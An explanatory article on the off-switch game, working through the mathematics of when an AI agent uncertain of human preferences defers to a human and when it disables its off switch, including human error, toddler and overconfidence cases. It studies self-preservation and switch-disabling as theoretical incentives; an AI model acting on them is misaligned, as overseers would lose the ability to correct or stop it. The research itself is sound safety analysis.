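# The off-switch game: when an AI agent unsure of human preferences disables its off switch, and how communication costs change the answer

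## What is the off-switch game?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a human and an AI agent that the human can switch off. The agent is considering an action but is not certain that the human wants it. It can carry out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, announce the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The model is used to work out which option a rational agent would choose, which bears on whether an off switch still protects anyone once the machine can reason about it. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model. The final version appeared in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

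The worry behind the game is much older. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not sound reassured. For decades people argued informally about whether a machine would let people turn it off. The game turns that question into a decision problem with a definite solution.

### Expected utility, and why a machine might resist shutdown

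A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers more. Few actions have a certain outcome, so a decision-maker needs a way to compare actions under uncertainty. The usual way is to multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility.

Suppose an assistant program could move its user's meeting to the morning. The change has a 0.9 probability of suiting her, which is worth +1, and a 0.1 probability of not suiting her, which is worth −1. Moving the meeting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Leaving it alone is worth 0, so a program that maximises expected utility and has only these two options moves it.

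Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea of maximising expected utility back to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the average value of outcomes. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that preferences must not run in a circle. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between them, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better.

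AI researchers adopted this picture of rationality. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that, as a consequence, sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves. Steve Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot whose utility depends only on the games it wins. It can't win games once it is unplugged, so futures in which it stays plugged in score higher. The robot therefore has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though its utility function doesn't include survival. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and said they are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

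In Russell's version, a robot has a single instruction, to fetch the coffee. He wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat the short form of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose the robot gets utility 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected utility is 1 − q if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, so disabling the switch is better whenever q is above zero.

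Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador disputed Russell's argument in a public exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival ends when the coffee arrives. That is true, but someone may want to stop the robot before then. LeCun also said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. This is a prediction about designers, and Russell replied that Facebook itself had for years built its platform to maximise clicks, an objective it later abandoned. Zador doubted that attacking the human was the best plan even for the robot, since people might retaliate. If interfering with the switch reduces the robot's payoff by k, the robot interferes only when q is greater than k. Russell's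 toy model sets k to zero, but k may be larger for real machines.

So the disagreement was mostly about what objectives people will write and how easily a machine could interfere. The off-switch game keeps the same arithmetic but changes the objective.

### An agent whose only goal is the human's utility

The chess robot and the coffee robot each have a fixed objective that their designers wrote in advance. Nothing a human does later gives either robot a reason to doubt that objective, so each robot treats an attempt to unplug it as an obstacle.

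In an assistance game, the human and the agent share one payoff, the human's utility, which the agent does not fully know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined these games under the name in its title. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for inferring what someone wants from what she does. In the formal definition, chance first picks the human's reward function from a known range of possibilities, and only the human sees which one. Both then act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward at every step.

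The agent shares the human's payoff without copying her tastes. A machine that watches someone in the morning may learn that she wants coffee. It should then help her get some, but it should not want coffee itself. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, compares this arrangement with an employer and an employee. An employer has to design wages and contracts around the employee's own interests, but the agent in an assistance game has no interests of its own, so any failure between the two players comes from the agent's lack of information.

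The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to show the agent what she wants, and the agent a reason to pay attention, although the rules require neither. The off-switch game is an assistance game that reduces this teaching and learning to one question and one answer. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues instead adjusted the agent's utility function to make it indifferent to shutdown.

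### The rules

U is the value of the proposed action to the human, on a scale where the agent being off counts as 0. The 0 is a convention, because adding the same number to the value of every outcome changes no decision. The human is better off with the action if U is positive and without it if U is negative.

The human knows U, but the agent has only a belief, which is a probability distribution over U's possible values. In the meeting example, the agent believes that U is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The human may have told the agent much about her preferences beforehand, but she cannot write down her whole utility function correctly, and the belief describes the uncertainty that remains. She may also know facts about the world that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent missing such a fact may choose something she knows to be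 disastrous, even if it has a perfect copy of her utility function.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, write out the order of play with the help of an imaginary player called Nature, a standard device in game theory for handling things that one player does not know. Nature moves first and fixes U. The human observes Nature's choice and the agent does not. The agent then picks one of three options:

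- It can **act directly**, which means carrying out the action without giving the human a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this, and in the game the two are the same move.
- It can **defer**, which means announcing the action and waiting.
- It can **switch itself off**, dropping the action without asking.

The human moves only if the agent defers. She can then press the off switch, or she can allow the action, in which case the agent does what it announced. Both players receive the same payoff:

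| The agent's choice | The human presses the switch | The human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act directly | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the top row, because the human's decision affects the payoff only when the agent defers. If the agent acts directly, the payoff is U even if she presses the off switch. If it switches itself off, she has no action left to allow. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether letting her decide is worthwhile.

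Wängberg and colleagues stress that the table fits any situation in which an agent can pass a decision to a human, not just those with a physical switch. For example, an assistant that asks before it sends an email is playing the same game.

### The incentive to defer

To compare the three rows, the agent needs a forecast of how the human will respond. Write π(U) for the chance that she allows an action of utility U. If π(1) = 0.95, for example, she lets through 95 per cent of the actions that are worth +1 to her. The incentive to defer, Δ, is then

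Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

E stands for the average over the agent's belief. The first term is the expected utility of deferring. For each possible U, the human lets the action go ahead with probability π(U), which yields U; otherwise she presses the switch and the payoff is 0. The second term is the best the agent can expect without her, which is the larger of E[U] from acting directly and 0 from switching itself off. Δ is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better alternative.

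If Δ is positive, deferring is the agent's best choice. If Δ is zero, deferring ties with the better alternative. If Δ is negative, the agent acts directly when E[U] is positive under its belief and switches itself off when E[U] is negative. Only acting directly disables the switch. An agent that switches itself off too easily may be useless, but it remains under human control.

In the meeting example E[U] is 0.8, so the alternative to beat is acting directly. Writing out both terms and collecting them gives

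Δ = 0.1 × (1 − π(−1)) − 0.9 × (1 − π(1)).

Deferring is worthwhile if the harm the human prevents by blocking the action when it is bad for her exceeds the benefit she loses by blocking it when it is good. Because the agent already thinks the action is probably good, mistaken refusals count nine times as much as correct ones, so her veto soon loses its value if she often refuses for no reason.

The formula is based entirely on the agent's own expectations, namely its belief about U and its forecast π. Wängberg and colleagues likewise say the choice depends on how confident the agent is that it will decide correctly itself, and how confident it is that the human will decide correctly if asked.

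### A switch pressed by lightning

Now suppose that a random event, such as a lightning strike or a coin toss, operates the switch instead of a human. The action goes ahead with fixed probability p, however good or bad it is, so π(U) = p for every U and the expected utility of deferring is p·E[U].

The expected utility of deferring to a random switch always lies between 0, which the agent gets by switching itself off, and E[U], which it gets by acting directly. It is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed the larger one, and deferring never beats the better alternative. In the meeting example, if the switch trips 1% of the time, deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, which is 0.008 less than acting directly. If the switch is a fair coin, deferring is worth 0.4. If the expected utility of the action were −0.8 instead, deferring to the coin would be worth −0.4, and the agent would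 do better to switch itself off. Deferring equals the better alternative only when E[U] is zero or when the switch is certain to produce the outcome the agent would have chosen.

Lightning carries no information about U. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* that an agent can average over any uncertainty about its objective that no later evidence will reduce. If the agent will never learn more about the meeting, it can treat the change as worth exactly 0.8 and behave no differently, so uncertainty alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working.

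What the human adds is a link between her choice and U. A standard identity about averages separates the two effects:

E[π(U)·U] = E[π(U)]·E[U] + Cov(π(U), U).

The first product is what the agent would get from a switch that allowed the action at random, as often as the human does on average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the human tends to allow actions more readily the better they are for her. The random switch can never do better than the alternatives, so Δ can be positive only if the covariance is positive and large enough to make up for what the random switch loses. If the human allows the action exactly when it is good for her, the covariance always makes up for this loss, so Δ is never negative, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove.

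The coffee robot is a special case. It is certain that U is 1, so it needs only one number to predict the human's choice, the probability 1 − q that she lets the action go ahead. Because U has only one possible value, her choice can't vary with it, and the formula gives Δ = −q. A robot that is sure of its objective therefore learns nothing about U from the human's choice and treats her control of the switch only as a risk of being interrupted.

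### What the model leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model that represents many more complicated situations. Their game has only one round, so the agent cannot build up a track record with the human or ask again later. The agent proposes one action, which it either carries out or drops. The human knows exactly what the action is and what it is worth to her. She and the agent share a single payoff, and there is no second person whose interests might differ from hers.

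When the agent announces its plan and the human answers, neither the message nor the wait reduces U, so the top row of the table includes no penalty for asking. The act of disabling the switch, which is the bad option, doesn't reduce U either.

The human's decision is also the agent's only source of further information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. An agent that could learn about her preferences in some other way might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide whether to go ahead.

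## Why would an agent unsure of human preferences leave its off switch alone?

Suppose the human never makes a mistake about her own interests, so she allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. Suppose also that the agent knows this and that there is no communication cost. Then, by Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deferring to her is never worse for the agent than acting directly or switching itself off, and it is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

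### The proof

If U is +1, a rational human lets the action go ahead and the payoff is +1, the same as from acting directly. If U is −1, she presses the switch and the payoff is 0, whereas acting directly would have given −1. Whatever U is, deferring gives the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than the agent would get by acting directly, which gives U, or by switching itself off, which gives 0.

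The agent doesn't know U, so it averages over its belief. If one quantity is at least as large as another in every case, its average is at least as large too. Therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected utility of deferring, and the right side is that of the better alternative. Δ is the left side minus the right, so it is never negative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, which applies to any function whose graph never bends downwards, such as max(U, 0), which is flat up to zero and then rises.

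For the second part of the theorem we need the size of the difference. Deferring beats acting directly only when U is negative, and the gain is then the harm avoided, −U. It beats switching off only when U is positive, and the gain is then U. Since Δ compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of the two average gains:

Δ = min( P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] ).

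Here P is the agent's probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, both terms are above zero, so Δ is too.

In the meeting example, acting directly has an expected utility of 0.8. If the agent defers, the human allows the change with probability 0.9, which yields +1, and blocks it with probability 0.1, which yields 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.9, and Δ = 0.1. This is the 0.1 chance that the new time doesn't suit her, multiplied by the one unit of harm that she prevents. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the change is probably bad, deferring is worth 0.1 and switching off is worth 0. Δ is again 0.1, so the agent defers even though it expects her to refuse.

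The argument holds even when the agent is confident. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, the agent reasons that the action must be good for the human if she lets it go ahead and bad for her if she presses the switch, so it has no reason to object in either case. An agent that is 99.9% sure the action is good for her still loses nothing by asking and expects to gain a little.

The first part of the proof doesn't use the agent's probabilities, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every U. An agent with a badly mistaken belief may misjudge how much it gains from asking a rational human, but asking can't leave it worse off.

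### Which uncertainty counts

The human's answer tells the agent only whether U is positive or negative. Suppose the agent is sure that the action is worth either +1 or +3 to her, but doesn't know which. She would allow the action in both cases, so Δ is zero even though the agent is uncertain about her preferences. The same holds if the agent is sure that the action would harm her but unsure how badly. The agent has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone only if it is unsure whether the action is better for her than doing nothing.

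The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If U is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, Δ is only 0.01. If the bad outcome is −50 instead of −1, the agent is just as confident that the action is good, but Δ is 0.5. An agent overseen by a rational human should therefore have the most reason to ask about actions that could go badly wrong, even if they probably won't.

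These two-outcome examples also represent beliefs with many possible values of U. Wängberg and colleagues show how to compute the agent's expected utilities by sorting the possible values of U into good and bad ones. With a rational human, Δ depends only on the probability of each group and the average value within it. A belief spread over thousands of possible values therefore gives the same Δ as a two-outcome belief with the same probabilities and averages.

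An agent's doubts about an action can also cancel its doubts about the alternative. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes a new risotto recipe to a human who already has a favourite. The agent is unsure how much she likes either one. Her decision depends on the difference between the two, so U is the value of the new recipe minus the value of the old one. If the agent has no idea how much she enjoys risotto in general but is sure she would slightly prefer the new recipe, its ignorance gives it no positive incentive to ask.

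### How fast the incentive shrinks

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a normal belief, or bell curve. Its mean μ is the agent's best estimate of U, and its standard deviation σ measures how unsure the agent is. About two thirds of the probability lies within one σ of the mean. Under a normal belief, U could be either positive or negative, so Δ is always above zero when the human is rational.

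The exact amount follows from an integral that decision theorists have used since the 1960s. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give it as

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

φ and Φ describe the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, equal to e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x, which is the probability of drawing a value below x. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 because half of the area lies below the mean.

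To get Δ, subtract the better alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. For positive μ the terms in μ combine to −μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ)), and 1 − Φ(μ/σ) is the same as Φ(−μ/σ) because the curve is symmetric. The case of negative μ works out the same way, with |μ|, the size of μ without its sign, in place of μ:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Suppose an action has μ = 1, so acting directly is worth 1 on average. With σ = 2, the formula gives Δ = 2 × 0.3521 − 1 × 0.3085, or about 0.396. The table repeats the calculation for two agents that are more confident and splits Δ into the probability that the action is bad and the average harm if it is.

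| σ | Probability that U is negative | Average harm if it is | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Halving σ from 2 to 1 cuts the incentive to about a fifth, and halving it again cuts the incentive to about a twentieth of its value at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25 it is roughly 0.000002. Δ falls this quickly because both of its factors shrink. As the agent grows surer, a bad outcome becomes less likely, and the bad outcomes that remain possible are mostly mild. The incentive never reaches zero, but at σ = 0.25 even a small disturbance would outweigh it.

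For a given σ, Δ is largest when the agent's estimate μ is 0, where it is about 0.4σ. It falls as μ moves away from 0 in either direction, just as it falls when σ shrinks. With σ = 1, Δ is 0.399 at μ = 0, 0.083 at μ = 1 and 0.008 at μ = 2. So an agent gains least from asking when it strongly favours or strongly opposes an action.

To apply the formula to the risotto example, suppose the agent expects the new recipe to be better by 1, and its belief about the value of each recipe has a standard deviation of 2. If its doubts about the two recipes are unrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.83 and Δ is about 0.70. If the doubts have a correlation of 0.9, because most of them concern how much she likes risotto in general, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.89 and Δ is about 0.06.

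The bell curve assumption affects how fast Δ declines, but not its sign. Wängberg and colleagues object that normal beliefs are often an unnatural assumption. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.99 to a U of about 1.05 and probability 0.01 to a U of about −3.98. Its belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as in the last row of the table, but Δ is about 0.04, more than nine times as large. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation makes a harm of that size practically impossible. The normal formula may therefore greatly understate the incentive for an agent whose main worry is a rare disaster.

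### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to an older theorem that the expected value of information is never negative. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised the underlying problem in 1957 with an example about betting on a horse. A gambler could use a probability of winning based only on the fact that a champion jockey will ride the horse, or one based on many other facts as well. Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

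Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the answer that the statistician I. J. Good gave in a 1967 note. Someone who looks at further evidence before acting can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of a single act for all of them. She could still pick the same act every time, so looking first can't lower her expected utility, and looking raises it unless one act is best whatever the result. Torsell finds a similar argument in an earlier paper, published in 1931 by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had proved an analogous result in a note he never published.

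In the meeting example, the evidence is the human's answer. If the agent must choose the same act for both answers, it does best by moving the meeting, which yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it can choose a different act for each answer, it moves the meeting when she would agree and leaves it alone when she wouldn't, which yields 0.9 + 0 = 0.9.

David Blackwell had proved a more general result in 1951. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second from the first by adding random errors or leaving parts out. Having no source is equivalent to having a copy with everything left out, so a free source is always at least as good as none.

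Health economists use the same calculation to decide whether more research is worthwhile. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the expected value of perfect information as the expected benefit of learning every unknown quantity before deciding. For a choice between a new policy and a status quo worth 0, this is E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), which equals Δ when the human is rational. The human gives the agent only a yes or a no, but this is as useful as the exact value of U when there are only two options.

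Lee and colleagues calculated such a figure from a trial of three inhaler treatments in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. The single-inhaler treatment was best in 80% of the random resamples of the data. If a year in full health is valued at 50,000 Canadian dollars, removing the remaining doubt about which treatment was best would have been worth 1,019 dollars per patient. A health service that already had a clear favourite would still have gained from a free answer, but it should not have paid more than that amount for the answer.

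The theorem assumes that looking is free. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out every kind of cost, including time and lost opportunities as well as money. Looking must also not change anything that the success of the act depends on. If the morning slot fills up while the assistant waits for a reply, its question wasn't free. Any cost is subtracted from Δ, and at σ = 0.5 in the table, a cost of 0.005 would be too much. Good also assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability, and his theorem need not hold for other agents.

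In Good's setting, a gambler who hears a tip still places the bet herself and can ignore a tipster she doesn't trust, whereas an agent that defers in the off-switch game has to accept the human's decision. This difference doesn't matter if the human is rational, because she decides as the agent would have decided after hearing her answer. If she sometimes makes mistakes, Good's theorem no longer guarantees that deferring is worthwhile.

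### An agent with no doubt

Now suppose that the agent is certain of U and puts all its probability on a single value u. There is nothing left to average over, and the general definition of Δ reduces to π(u)·u − max(u, 0), where π(u) is the probability that the human allows the action. Written out separately for good and bad actions, this is

Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u ≥ 0,

Δ = u·π(u) if u < 0.

Neither expression can be positive. Δ is zero only if the human is certain to allow the action when it is good, or to block it when it is bad. This gives Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which states that for an agent certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal if and only if she is rational. Even then, deferring only ties with the best alternative. The preprint of their paper swaps the two cases, which would make Δ zero or positive for any human. Wängberg and colleagues, in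 their summary of the result, describe the incentive with a rational human as positive, but it is zero.

An agent that is certain of U, like the coffee robot, has no incentive to leave its off switch alone. It learns nothing from the human's choice, which it expects to change the outcome only if she makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues find the same pattern in their version of the game, and they point out that it would hold even if the agent were certain of the wrong utility.

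A tie is also weak protection, because the model doesn't determine what an indifferent agent will do. The agent in the meeting example favours asking by a margin of 0.1, so it can tolerate some imperfection in the human or in the channel between them. An agent certain that the change is worth +1 has no margin. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, Δ is −0.000001, and the agent calculates that it does better by disabling the switch.

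## When does human error lead the agent to disable the switch?

People misread messages and answer in a hurry, so a supervisor who is always right is a strong assumption. Give the human in the meeting example a fixed chance ε of choosing wrongly. She then blocks a good change with probability ε and lets a bad one through with probability ε. Deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × ε = 0.9 − ε.

Acting directly is still worth 0.8, because that option never reaches her. The incentive to defer is therefore

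Δ = 0.1 − ε.

If the agent expects the human to err 5% of the time, it asks. At 10% it is indifferent between asking and acting, and above 10% it disables the switch and acts without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on assistance games, lists three assumptions that need only change slightly for an agent to lose its corrigibility (its acceptance of human correction). One of them is that the human is rational.

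The 10% threshold is the agent's own chance of being wrong, because on its own it would move the meeting, and that would be a mistake one time in ten. The same holds for any action worth +u with probability p and −u otherwise. If p is above one half, the agent would act and be wrong with probability 1 − p, and deferring beats acting by u(1 − p − ε). If p is below one half, the agent would drop the action and be wrong with probability p, and deferring beats dropping it by u(p − ε). So when the stakes are equal, the agent defers if it expects the human to err less often than it would.

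A human who is right 85% of the time isn't accurate enough for this agent to defer to. Out of 1,000 proposed changes, 900 are good, and she wrongly refuses 135 of them. The other 100 are bad, and she rightly refuses 85. About 61% of her refusals are mistakes, so the agent would still think a change more likely to be good than bad after she refuses it.

The error rate at which the agent stops asking also depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. For the earlier action worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, Δ becomes 0.5 − 1.49ε. The agent keeps asking the human until she errs about a third of the time, even though it would be wrong only 1% of the time if it acted without asking.

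The kind of error she makes also matters. If she never blocks a good meeting change but misses half of the bad ones, Δ is 0.05. If she catches every bad change but also blocks one good change in eight, Δ falls to −0.0125. When the agent favours an action, it has most reason to bypass a human who presses the switch too readily, because a human who never blocks a good action cannot push Δ below zero, however many bad ones she misses.

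The agent can be wrong even when it has no doubts about the human's preferences. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, says that an agent whose goal is fully settled is sure of both the goal and its own competence in pursuing it. An assistant that knows exactly which meeting times its user likes but sometimes misreads the calendar still has a reason to ask.

### Errors that are likelier when little is at stake

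A fixed error rate makes the human as likely to approve a catastrophe as a minor nuisance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model, in which she errs mostly when the choice hardly matters. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/η)),

where η is the size of the noise in her decisions. If U is 0 she tosses a coin. With η = 1, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, 5% of the time at +3 or −3, and less than 1% of the time at +5 or −5. As η approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit she tosses a coin over everything. In the meeting example her error rate reaches 10% at an η of about 0.46, and beyond that the agent acts directly.

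This kind of human can be very noisy and still be useful against rare disasters. In the example with the outcome of −50, when η is 10, she refuses almost half of the good actions but lets the disaster through less than 1% of the time. Δ is about 0.03, so the agent still asks her. If her error rate were fixed, the agent would stop asking once that rate reached 34%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem covers any pattern of human error, provided that the agent has a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It uses the idea of a correction, which is the human overriding the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, she corrects the agent by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she corrects it by allowing the action. The theorem states that

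Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction),

where π′(U) is the slope of π, the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better.

As with the switch pressed by lightning, the proof splits the value of deferring into μ·E[π(U)] plus the covariance of π(U) and U. For a normal belief, the covariance equals σ²E[π′(U)] by Stein's lemma. The lemma follows from the fact that the normal density p(u) has derivative −(u − μ)p(u)/σ². Substituting this into the integral for the covariance and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to π.

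The last step is to subtract the better alternative, max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, the terms in μ combine to −μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, max(μ, 0) is zero and the term is −|μ|·E[π(U)], where E[π(U)] is the probability that she allows the action. Both results equal −|μ| times the probability of a correction. The preprint's proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the theorem is right.

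The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the corrections came at random, like lightning. Each one would then cost |μ| on average. The first term is the gain from the link between her answers and U. For the noisy human, its average slope is

E[π′(U)] = (1/η)·E[π(U)(1 − π(U))].

This is small if η is large, because her answer then barely depends on U. It is also small if the agent can already predict her answer, because π(1 − π) is close to zero when she is almost certain to say yes or almost certain to say no.

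Two extremes help to check the theorem. A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the first term becomes σφ(μ/σ), as in the error-free formula. If the human decides by tossing a coin, π has a slope of zero and Δ is −|μ|/2. If the slope of π is negative on average, so that the human tends to allow worse actions more readily, Δ is negative and the agent never defers.

The averages have no simple formula for the noisy human above, but they do for a close relative. Benavoli and colleagues, in their signalling version of the game, let the human judge values with a normally distributed error. If s is the standard deviation of her error about U, and τ = √(σ² + s²), the incentive is

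Δ = (σ²/τ)φ(μ/τ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/τ).

In the table, μ = 1 and s = 1, so the human misjudges an action worth +1 or −1 about 16% of the time.

| σ | Gain from her judgement | Cost of corrections | Δ | Δ if she never erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.327 | 0.318 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.186 | −0.126 | 0.004 |

The same human keeps control of an agent with σ = 2 but loses control of the two more confident agents. At σ = 0.5, the agent acts directly as soon as s exceeds about 0.23. A human with s = 0.23 would misjudge an action worth −1 about once in 100,000 times, which seems a very high standard. The standard is so high because a confident agent expects any bad action to be only slightly bad, and the human often misjudges such actions.

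### The toddler in the self-driving car

In both of these models, people are most reliable when the most is at stake. That is plausible for someone choosing between two meeting times, but important decisions can also be the hardest to understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a responsible designer would not put a large, tempting off switch within the child's reach.

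The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, so μ is positive and σ is small. The toddler might press the button for no reason. If something were wrong with the car's driving, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem or respond properly. The gain from the toddler's judgement is therefore close to zero, while a random stop would do real harm, so Δ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

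Few people would want the car to behave differently with a toddler. But the car relies on its own estimate of the passenger's judgement, and the same inequality leads it to disable the switch for any adult whose judgement it rates no higher than a toddler's. If that estimate is wrong, the adult loses a switch they would have used well.

Human error can lead the agent to drop an action rather than disable the switch. Suppose the probabilities in the meeting example are swapped, so that the change is good with probability 0.1 and bad with probability 0.9. If the human errs 15% of the time, deferring is worth 0.1 × 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.05, because she may approve a bad change. Acting directly is worth −0.8 and switching itself off is worth 0, so the agent drops the action without asking her. It has no reason to disable the switch, since it doesn't want to go ahead.

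If μ is exactly zero, both alternatives to asking are worth nothing, so the agent defers to any human whose answers depend even slightly on U.

Unfortunately, a positive μ is probably the usual case, because agents choose what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the agent proposes something better than the status quo whenever it can, so they count every failure to defer as disabling the switch.

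### The price of a less certain agent

A designer who worries about error-prone customers could make the agent less certain of U. Raising σ raises Δ, so an agent with enough added uncertainty will leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of doing this. In their model, the designer knows from market research how U varies across customers, and each customer gives the agent a noisy signal of her own U. The designer can program the agent to treat the signal as noisier than it is, which leaves the agent less certain of U.

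"The Off-Switch Game" found that a system is most valuable to the customer when σ, the agent's uncertainty about human preferences, matches the uncertainty that the evidence supports. Raising σ further strengthens the agent's incentive to defer but makes the system less valuable.

The meeting example shows why there is a peak. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.9 chance that a change is good, and the human errs 15% of the time. An agent that believes the evidence acts directly, and the average payoff is 0.8. If the designer makes it believe the chance is 0.8 instead, it thinks it would err 20% of the time, so it asks, and the average payoff is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The human loses 0.05 per decision by having control over the switch. Overconfidence can also lower the payoff. If the human errs only 5% of the time and the agent believes the chance is 0.99, it acts without asking and the average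 payoff is 0.8, when asking would have given 0.85.

Guaranteeing a given minimum Δ also led to a sharper fall in value when the agent had more actions to choose from. This is probably because the best-looking of many candidates tends to have a high μ, which weakens the agent's incentive to ask, so the designer has to exaggerate the agent's doubt further. At the extreme, an agent with no idea what the customer wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it will probably be harder to create incentives for oversight in systems that make more complex decisions.

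These loss figures hold only if the designer's evidence is sound. If the market research missed a group of customers for whom the action is a disaster, an agent programmed with extra doubt might do better than one that matched the research exactly. A designer may reasonably accept a loss of 0.05 per decision to guard against that, but she can't use the model to determine whether the protection is worth the loss.

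### Human error as a reversed utility function

Game theory normally assumes that all players are rational, but a human who errs at random is not. Wängberg and colleagues solved this by treating her errors as changes in her preferences. She has only two options, so the wrong one is always the one that gives her less utility. A human who chooses correctly with probability p therefore behaves exactly like a rational player who has her true utility function u with probability p and the reversed function −u with probability 1 − p.

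In their version, Nature first fixes U and then decides whether the human has her true utility function or the reverse of it. The agent observes neither move. Sorting the values of U into good and bad gives four cases. When the human has her true utility function, she and the agent want the same outcome. When she has the reversed one, her gain is the agent's loss, so she blocks good actions and allows bad ones. They therefore model the game as non-cooperative, although the agent is still trying to maximise the human's true utility.

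Averaging over the four cases, deferring is worth

P(U ≥ 0)·r₊·g − P(U < 0)·(1 − r₋)·h.

Here g is the average value of a good action and h the average harm of a bad one. The chance that she decides correctly is r₊ if the action is good and r₋ if it is bad. The printed theorem has r₋ where its own proof correctly has 1 − r₋, and the corollary that compares deferring with acting directly has a similar misprint. With both corrected, the agent prefers deferring to acting directly when

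P(U < 0)·r₋·h > P(U ≥ 0)·(1 − r₊)·g.

In the meeting example this becomes 0.1 × (1 − ε) > 0.9 × ε, which gives the 10% threshold again.

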